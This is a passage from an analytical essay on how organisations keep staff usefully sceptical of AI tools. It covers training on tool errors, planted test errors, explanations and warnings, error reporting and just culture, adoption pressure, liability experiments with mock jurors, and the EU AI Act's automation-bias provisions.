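Once a hospital has collected some errors, it can let staff experience them in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested whether this works better than a warning alone. In their experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The aid worked perfectly for the other half.

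In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in practice. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned had needed a live failure to learn what the others had learned in practice. The groups were tiny, but this is the result an organisation would want from such training.

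The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Experience of missed alarms had taught them to look only for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely when the aid was silent. In a later experiment with 45 people, those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were also very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis a week afterwards.

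*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments support the narrower claim that training on one kind of error does not protect people from another. A course for radiologists would therefore need examples of both tumours the tool missed and healthy tissue it marked by mistake.

Teaching people to open the evidence isn't enough either. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked up every reading that contradicted it. In a later experiment with the same simulated spacecraft, 11 of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had done the same. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading. So even if a log records that a doctor opened a scan, she may not have taken in what was on it.

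More research exists on training in which people make the errors themselves. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a meta-analysis by Keith and Frese, found an average benefit of 0.44 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.56 for performance after training and 0.80 for tasks unlike those in the training. At 0.80, the average trainee would outperform about 79% of people trained in other ways. An experiment in Keith's thesis, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, found that people who learned to avoid errors did better during the training but worse on new tasks afterwards. A manager who compares two courses by their final-day scores could therefore choose the one that prepares people less well for new tasks.

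This research applies only indirectly to AI tools. The thesis also found larger benefits for tasks with clear feedback (0.57). Someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet can often see that something has gone wrong, but a chatbot's wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one, so a trainer has to reveal the error.

### Planted errors in live work

Airports test their security officers during ordinary work with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the officer flags it, a message appears explaining that it was a test, and if not, the message shows what the officer missed. This measures how well officers detect threats and gives them more practice than real threats would.

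They need the practice because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

If a hospital plants 20 errors among an AI tool's outputs and the reviewing team catches 14, the observed catch rate is 70%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the manager can't tell whether the team catches most errors or fewer than half. To narrow the interval to ten percentage points either side, the hospital would have to plant about 80 errors.

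The hospital can also use the catch rate for planted errors to estimate how many real errors the team missed. If the team caught 21 real errors in the same month, a 70% catch rate implies that there were about 30 in total and that the team missed about nine. Given the interval above, the number missed could be from about three to 25.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. They are probably easier, because people can plant only the kinds of error they already know about. If so, the hospital will underestimate how many real errors it misses. For the same reason, planted errors can't reveal a limit that nobody has found yet.

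Frequent tests may also change how readily people override the tool. The ideal reviewer described earlier catches 10% of errors when 1% of outputs are wrong. If the hospital adds about 42 planted errors to every 1,000 real cases, the error rate rises to 5%, and a reviewer who adapts to that rate catches 32% of errors. In every 1,000 real cases, the reviewer then catches about two more real errors and makes about six more needless overrides. Leaving aside the extra work, this is worthwhile if a missed error is at least three times as harmful as a needless override.

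It is less clear how much this improves detection of real threats. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the country's airports had used projected images for years. The investigators carried some of the items on their bodies rather than in their bags, so this was not a clean test of the method.

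A hospital also has to keep its fake errors away from patients. An airport can cancel a test as soon as the officer responds, but a wrong dose planted in a live prescription could reach a patient if the software failed to withdraw it. Mixing closed cases into the reviewers' queue would be safer, because decisions about those cases would have no effect.

### Telling users about the limits

Describing a tool's limits to users before they start takes much less effort. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on 418 members of the British public. Participants saw 15 AI predictions of whether a skin lesion was melanoma, each with a reliability score and a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

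The groups differed in what they saw beforehand. One group saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident predictions, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

Telling people about this weakness had a small effect. The fifth group's ratings of individual predictions corresponded to the AI's performance differently from those of the group without examples, but the difference was significant on only three of six performance measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. On a general trust questionnaire, the gap between the two groups disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Whether people had seen good or bad examples made no difference.

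The set of 15 predictions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the tool matters more than advance information. But much of that 31% may simply reflect differences in the AI's accuracy between sets. Someone who rates every prediction at 70% is perfectly calibrated if the AI gets 70% of their cases right, and 20 points off if it gets 50% right, even if they noticed nothing about its accuracy. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

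Participants' calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, but they never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. They made no decisions, so the experiment measured their trust rather than their reliance.

A stated limit may help users more if they can apply it to the case in front of them. A nurse who knows that blurred photographs can change the result can check for blur and retake the picture. In the spacecraft simulation, by contrast, the researchers said only that the aid could fail, and most people who had only that warning missed the first failure.

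### Explanations can help or mislead

An explanation could show users that an output is wrong if, for example, a heat map highlights a ruler beside a mole instead of the mole. But it can also make a wrong output more convincing. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge, with help from an AI, whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers tampered with some of its inputs to make it err.

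Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, and this had two opposing effects. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held those views were more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But when those views were accounted for, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer. The researchers found no comparable effects on accepting correct advice.

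This is a plausible account of how explanations can backfire, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The experiment randomly assigned only the explanations, and participants rated the AI's competence and responsibility after finishing all 12 tasks. Some of them may have rated the AI as competent because they had followed it so often. Matschak and colleagues also used a task with little at stake, and participants received no feedback.

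Citations similarly seem to make doctors more likely to accept a language model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

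In the earlier example of 100 cases, the tool alone was right in 16 and the reviewer alone in six. At these rates, supporting citations would raise the number of right decisions from about 85 to 88, but the reviewer would resist only about two of the six wrong outputs instead of five or six. The hospital would see better results overall and might not notice that its doctors were catching far fewer of the tool's errors. However, the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and some may have been more generous to a source because they already found the answer convincing. Removing the citations might therefore change less than these figures suggest.

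Other experiments with doctors give mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning helped doctors most, raising their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors agree more with a model's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

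Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased tool. In their experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, one deliberately biased model diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heat-map explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, but the clinicians mostly didn't use this clue to the bias.

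Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and argue that adding explanations to an opaque model is the wrong goal. They reason that if an explanation matched the model's workings completely, the model would no longer be opaque, so any explanation of an opaque model must be inaccurate or of unknown accuracy. They would instead have experts verify the outputs and certify the system. But an approximate explanation can still expose an error, so their argument doesn't show that explanations are useless. It is a good reason to judge an explanation by whether users catch more errors with it, and not by whether they say they understand the tool.

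### Answering before seeing the advice

An organisation can instead make users commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two similar ones, in which users had to ask for the AI's advice or wait for it. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so those most likely to follow wrong advice may gain the least.

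Professionals who answer before seeing an AI's advice may reject more of that advice overall. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctors gave theirs. Both groups outperformed doctors with only conventional resources. In the preprint, average scores were 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% without AI, and the difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Neither group clearly outperformed the AI alone. Because the AI was so accurate, the doctors saw few wrong answers, so the trial doesn't show how well answering first protects them when the AI is wrong.

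Recording an opinion before seeing the tool's advice adds more work in some jobs than in others. A radiologist who would look at the scan anyway loses a few seconds. A caseworker who wants a summary of a long file has no opinion to record yet, and would probably type something brief to get past the screen. Where the step adds little work, the hospital also gains a record of these first opinions, which it needs to measure overreliance and underreliance.

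### Warnings about individual cases

Warnings can direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors followed flawed advice despite their AI training, so Qazi and colleagues tested warnings in a new trial with 72 doctors. The new trial similarly used six written cases and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations, which now came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on medical tests, then a score and a traffic light for the specific recommendation.

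The scores and lights came from the average rating of three language models from different families. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the average accuracy figure.

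Did the warnings also make doctors reject correct advice? The 7.6 points are an average over cases with correct and flawed advice, and neither of the two registered outcomes measures the rejection of correct advice. This matters because half the recommendations in the trial were flawed, while a tool in everyday use should be wrong much less often. If *f* is the change in score when the advice is flawed and *c* the change when it is correct, the trial shows only that

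$$\frac{f + c}{2} = 7.6.$$

For a tool that is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the overall effect of the warnings would be

$$ef + (1-e)c = 15.2e + (1-2e)c.$$

The table shows what different values of *c* would mean in daily work, all of them consistent with the trial's average.

| Change with correct advice | Change with flawed advice | Overall, if 50% of advice is flawed | Overall, if 10% is flawed | Overall, if 5% is flawed |
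|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | +12.2 | +7.6 | +3.9 | +3.5 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| −2.0 | +17.2 | +7.6 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| −5.0 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −2.5 | −3.7 |

If the warnings lowered doctors' performance by just two points when the advice was correct, they would do slightly more harm than good with a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases. But a green light may have made doctors more willing to accept correct advice, in which case the warnings would help at any error rate. Qazi and colleagues could resolve this by reporting results separately for correct and incorrect advice, and a hospital should want those results before buying such a system.

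Deliberate errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones, because the researchers inserted them and the three models had no particular reason to share them. But a misleading patient description could lead all three to make the same error and produce a green light. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that in one dataset, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

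### What lasts in daily work

Little is known about how long the effects of error training last. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training. In the experiment with 45 people and a week's delay, training gave the groups different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. Participants may have forgotten their training, but they may also have adjusted their trust in similar ways because they all met the same errors during the test.

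Short refreshers may slow the decline. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that brief bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare targets between bursts. A radiology department could copy this with ten minutes of practice on known errors at the start of a shift, which would be easier to arrange than planting errors in live work.

Warnings and answer-first rules don't depend on users' memory, but they may stop working once they are switched off. The doctors in the 2026 trial had the warnings throughout, so nobody knows whether they would have checked more carefully afterwards. They might have checked less, because after a year with traffic-light warnings a doctor could come to assume that an answer with a green light, or no light, needs no checking, much as some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. A hospital could test this after six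 months by giving doctors some closed cases with the lights hidden and comparing the number of errors they catch with the number caught by colleagues who never had the lights.

An update to the tool can make what staff have learned out of date. The hospital can save the difficult cases from its silent trial and run each new version on them before release, which shows which old errors remain and whether the tool now gets wrong any cases it used to get right. The saved cases won't include new kinds of error, so a major update needs another silent trial, and staff need practice on the errors it finds before they use the new version on patients.

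## What must an organisation do to keep scepticism useful?

Silent trials and saved test cases reveal some of a tool's errors, and staff find others while they work. A doctor who corrects a wrong output protects that patient, but colleagues will meet the same error unless she reports it, someone investigates, and the finding reaches other users and the supplier.

Other users never learn from most of a tool's errors. Suppose staff notice half of the errors and report a fifth of those they notice. Investigators explain half of the reported errors, and half of the explanations reach other users. Then other users can learn from only 2.5% of the errors (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), or one in 40. If staff noticed every error, investigators explained every report, or every explanation reached other users, any one of these changes would raise that to one in 20. If staff reported every error they noticed,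 it would rise to one in eight.

Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson watched hospital nurses deal with everyday problems such as missing supplies. They reported in 2003 that nurses usually worked around a problem and seldom told anyone who could stop it from recurring. The nurses had patients waiting, and coping alone looked like competence. A doctor who fixes a chatbot's summary without reporting the error is also working around the problem.

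### How pilots warn each other

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report safety problems. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, began to receive the reports instead. NASA still runs the scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

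Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe to NASA, including near misses. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Experienced pilots and controllers at NASA read the reports, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and then remove the names. They alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard, such as an airport or a manufacturer, and share other lessons through a newsletter and a public database.

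NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and nobody can calculate an error rate from voluntary reports. But the reporting scheme is good at revealing that a problem exists. Knowing about the United crew's near miss could have alerted TWA to the hazard.

A hospital that set up error reporting for AI would have to collect more than a description, because "the chatbot got the dose wrong" gives the supplier almost nothing to investigate. Each report would need the input, the output and the software version, since a language model may answer the same question differently the next time and an update may change the tool. Ideally, staff could capture all three with one click.

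Some large organisations that use AI have lacked a basic route for such reports. In January 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track and resolve risks from the AI chat tools its clinicians were using.

People who have a way to report problems with AI may not think to use it for their own overreliance. Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about medical devices that use machine learning. Only 7% concerned how people had used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as the others. People may report such problems mainly when a patient is hurt, because otherwise nothing seems to have broken. Adding the question "Did you follow an output that turned out to be wrong?" to the reporting form might bring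 in more of the harmless cases.

### Making it safe to report

Staff will keep errors to themselves if they expect punishment. Under a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment, but the organisation still punishes recklessness. The psychologist James Reason suggested telling them apart by asking whether someone else with the same training, in the same situation, would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing this person will not prevent the next error.

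Protecting staff who report problems can greatly increase the number of reports. In Denmark, a 2001 law let aviation staff report incidents confidentially and without penalty. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year afterwards, up from about 15 the year before. The increase came from controllers reporting events they had previously kept quiet about, many of them minor.

An employer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, used the override function on a computerised medicine cabinet and gave a patient a fatal dose of the wrong drug. She admitted the mistake at once. She had missed several warnings, but she testified that overrides were routine at the hospital at the time. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and many nurses said the verdict would discourage others from being honest.

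Fear of a colleague's reaction can also keep people quiet. Edmondson calls a team psychologically safe if its members believe they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a senior doctor. She came to the idea through a study of eight hospital nursing units, published in 1996. She expected better teams to make fewer medication errors, but detected error rates, which differed about tenfold between units, were higher in units with better leadership and teamwork. A second researcher, who knew neither the rates nor the hypothesis, then found that the units with more detected errors discussed mistakes more openly.

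The study shows why managers should be careful about ranking teams by reported errors. Suppose one ward makes 40 errors with an AI tool and reports 10% of them, while another makes 20 and reports 60%. The first ward files four reports and the second files 12. A manager who ranks wards by reports will praise the first ward, which made twice as many errors, and teach the second to report less. The study doesn't show that open teams make fewer errors, because it covered only eight units and nobody could count the errors that went undetected.

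Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano studied 16 hospitals learning a new way of operating on the heart. Teams adopted it more successfully when the surgeon presented it as something the whole team had to learn and encouraged others to speak up. A consultant could introduce a new AI tool in the same way.

### Borrowing from aircraft carriers

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), describe five habits of high-reliability organisations. These organisations treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, and pay close attention to front-line work. They also prepare to recover from errors they did not foresee, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

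In one example, a seaman on an aircraft carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Commanders diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. His report had disrupted the whole ship, and he may well have caused the problem himself, but the next day they commended him in a ceremony on deck. Everyone on board learned that people who speak up are commended for it.

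A hospital could let any nurse suspend an AI tool for one kind of case until someone has looked into the nurse's concern. Some suspensions would be needless, but if the hospital complained about those, nurses would wait until they were certain, and more patients would receive wrong outputs in the meantime.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, and three colleagues objected in 2009 that the high-reliability researchers had studied organisations with unusual advantages. These organisations used well-understood technology that changed slowly, so staff had years to learn how it failed. They also had money for training and spare capacity. An aircraft carrier's crew rehearses for months before a deployment, but hospital staff may get an hour's training before they start using an AI tool, and the supplier may change the tool a few months later.

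This objection weakens the case for copying everything these organisations do. It applies less to habits that help people learn about unfamiliar technology, such as rewarding someone who reports a small anomaly. Carriers also replace much of their crew every year, so they do not depend on a stable group of experienced staff. Spare capacity is harder to copy, because an organisation that bought a tool to save staff time has often already used up the time saved.

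### How a shortcut becomes normal

An organisation can also lose its scepticism gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this happening at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, but from the second flight in 1981 engineers found damaged rings on some recovered boosters. They analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and approved further flights. They came to expect damage, and judged new cases against earlier ones. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986 a joint failed, and all seven astronauts on board *Challenger* died.

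Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most people followed the procedures, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before it. She rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule.

The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before, but 24 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 12%, with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for a tool's clean cases. The engineers learned more from the damaged rings than from the safe landings.

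A radiology department might require doctors to read each scan before opening the AI's result. In a busy week, some doctors open the result first, with no known harm to patients. Six months later, a new doctor learns the shortcut as the normal procedure. The department can guard against this by counting how often doctors skip the first reading. It can also write down in advance which findings would make it suspend the tool, because otherwise it will judge them against whatever has become normal.

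### Pressure to use the tool

Managers can speed up this drift by rewarding AI use. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told everyone in his department to log in to its new AI platform, GenAI.mil, and make AI part of their daily work. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfect systems. That judgement may be right in some wars, but it gives a junior officer who doubts an output a good reason to stay silent.

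The FDA told all its centres to adopt generative AI by 30 June 2025. In July, CNN reported that employees had found made-up studies in the output of Elsa, the agency's AI assistant. One employee said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was unreliable. The agency replied that staff didn't have to use Elsa, and in December it announced that more than 70% of them did use it. That figure doesn't measure how many outputs staff checked or how many were wrong.

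Ranking teams by how much they use an AI tool can put the worse team first. If a tool helps with 60 of every 100 tasks and makes the other 40 worse, a team that uses it only where it helps scores 60%, while a team that uses it for everything scores 100%. Britain's Department for Business and Trade found a similar mix when it tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024. Most users were satisfied, according to its 2025 evaluation. In observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised reports faster and better, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less well. Few people were observed, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Even so, a target for daily use would have rewarded both kinds of work equally.

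Targets for agreeing with a tool discourage staff from acting on their doubts. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, wanted staff to keep patients' time in rehabilitation within 1% of an algorithm's prediction, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not determine coverage. But a 1% margin leaves case managers hardly any room to act on information the algorithm lacks, such as whether the patient has stairs at home.

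Reviewers can also lack the time to disagree. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software found a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna said the process was for simple, low-cost claims and sped up payment. But 1.2 seconds is too short to review a medical decision, so the doctors' signatures showed only that they had approved the software's output.

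Some pressure to adopt a tool is reasonable, because people who never try it can't learn what it does well. A hospital could ask every doctor to use a new tool on 20 closed cases and then set no further usage target. If a doctor objects to the tool, the hospital could ask her for an example of the problem. Her example would give the hospital a test case, and even if she has none, she will know what evidence would help.

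Training can also press people to trust a tool. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page on military AI recommends user feedback, realistic testing and red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy, but it describes the aim of education and training as building confidence. Good training should lower confidence in a tool for the uses where it fails. In *Trust in AI*, a study of British military command, Balis and O'Neill (2022) come closer to this when they write that commanders must understand AI well enough to challenge it. They regard the organisation around the tool as the most difficult and arguably the most critical dimension of trust.

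### Who takes the blame

After an accident, blame often falls on the last person who could have intervened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a human operator who had only limited control over a technological system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe whose repair set off the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Even so, news coverage focused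 on the operators' errors.

Elish doesn't claim that operators are always blameless, and another of her examples shows how responsibility can be shared. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers, and the company had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. An inquiry that considered only the driver's conduct would have left the next driver doing the same dull task alone.

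After an error involving an AI tool, investigators can ask whether the user had the time, information and authority to reject the output. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had all three. The Post Office branch operators who doubted Horizon lacked the authority, and a reviewer with a few seconds per case lacks the time. When any of the three is missing, punishing the user doesn't fix the cause of the error.

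Accountability can still improve checking, depending on what people are accountable for. In Skitka and Mosier's later experiment, students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task, such as response speed. In the 1998 simulator study, telling pilots that they would be held accountable made no measurable difference, but pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may also feel more responsible. Together, the experiments suggest that a hospital should review the quality of its doctors' decisions, including those that agree with the tool, and shouldn't expect much from warning doctors that they are responsible.

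### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees

Doctors expect to be blamed when a decision involving AI goes wrong. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others worried about going against an AI's advice and turning out to be wrong.

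Experiments with mock jurors suggest the second worry is justified. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. For a missed brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

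Suppose a radiologist cares only about lawsuits, and that her chance of losing one equals the share of jurors against her. She orders a second scan when the expected cost of a lawsuit exceeds the cost of the scan. If her chance of losing rises from 56% to 75%, she will order the scan at a level of suspicion a quarter lower. If she used to dismiss findings with less than a 4% chance of being a bleed, she will now dismiss only those below 3%. Some of the extra scans will find a bleed, but most will cause patients needless anxiety and expense. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also points out this drawback.

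When both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when they knew how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. According to lead author Michael Bernstein, knowing that AI makes errors also made jurors more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. A hospital that measures its AI tool's error rates may therefore protect its patients and also its doctors if they are sued.

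The order of work also affects how people judge a doctor. In a 2026 study by the same group, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed a bleed flagged by an AI. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, 75% found fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. The study did not examine why, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second look would help when the AI misses the abnormality. Looking twice also takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time.

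Judgements about treatment follow a similar pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's decision after a drug harmed a cancer patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated the decision from 1 (least reasonable) to 7. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany.

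The published comparisons combine the effects of disagreeing with the AI and departing from standard care, because a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose does both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of disagreement.

| Who judged | Standard dose: with the AI's advice | Standard dose: against it | Nonstandard dose: with the AI's advice | Nonstandard dose: against it |
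|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The 6.07 corrects an evident misprint of 60.07.)

In 2020, the penalty for going against the AI was 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. Three years later, the American penalty was 0.42 points, about a third as large. The German public's penalty was smaller still, and indistinguishable from zero for the nonstandard dose. German doctors' opinions matter most in German courts, which rely on medical experts rather than juries. These doctors clearly penalised disagreement only when the treating doctor had also departed from the standard dose.

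The American penalty may have shrunk because people have become less impressed by AI, but the two samples may also differ in other ways. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants, mostly for incomplete surveys or failed attention checks. None of these experiments included real testimony or jury deliberation.

All of them also begin with a patient who came to harm. A doctor who rejects wrong AI advice and protects the patient never appears before a jury, so courts rarely see the benefit of her scepticism. Her employer can see that benefit if it records the times she was right to override the AI and mentions them when it assesses her work.

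### What suppliers promise

Suppliers often leave the checking to the customer. OpenAI tells users in its terms to evaluate the accuracy of outputs and not to rely on them as their only source of truth. Palantir took a similar position on the data behind the Minab strike. Such warnings may be fair, but a reviewer who receives 1,000 outputs a day has probably never read them, and they give that reviewer no more time to check.

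In 2024 Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford noted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that suppliers of medical AI use disclaimers and contract terms to shift liability to hospitals. They advised hospitals to negotiate these terms while suppliers are keen to sell. A hospital could ask for a list of known errors, notice before each update, and a promise to pass its error reports on to other customers. That promise matters most for shared learning, because only the supplier knows who else uses the tool.

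### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and "remain aware" of this tendency. High-risk systems include many tools used in medicine, policing and the courts, but these rules do not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

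If a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The checks must be separate because two people who each count on the other may miss as many errors as one. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match in these fields can do great harm.

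Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how Article 14 divides responsibility. The supplier must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the customer's organisation, where workload and management contribute to it. A separate article requires the customer to assign oversight to competent people but does not mention the bias. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer, which would be needed to prove that the reviewer was biased. They propose that the technical standards that will add detail to the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

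The experiments described earlier give a further reason for doubt, since neither AI training nor a general warning reliably protected people. A supplier could satisfy the words "remain aware" with an on-screen notice, which would probably change little.

Article 4 of the Act originally required suppliers and customers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, weakened this to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any individual's level. The stated reason was the burden on organisations, particularly smaller ones. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the European Commission had proposed dropping the duty altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form. Records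 of training courses may now be enough to comply, even if nobody tests whether staff can spot an AI tool's errors.

The amendments left the text of Article 14 alone but postponed it.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
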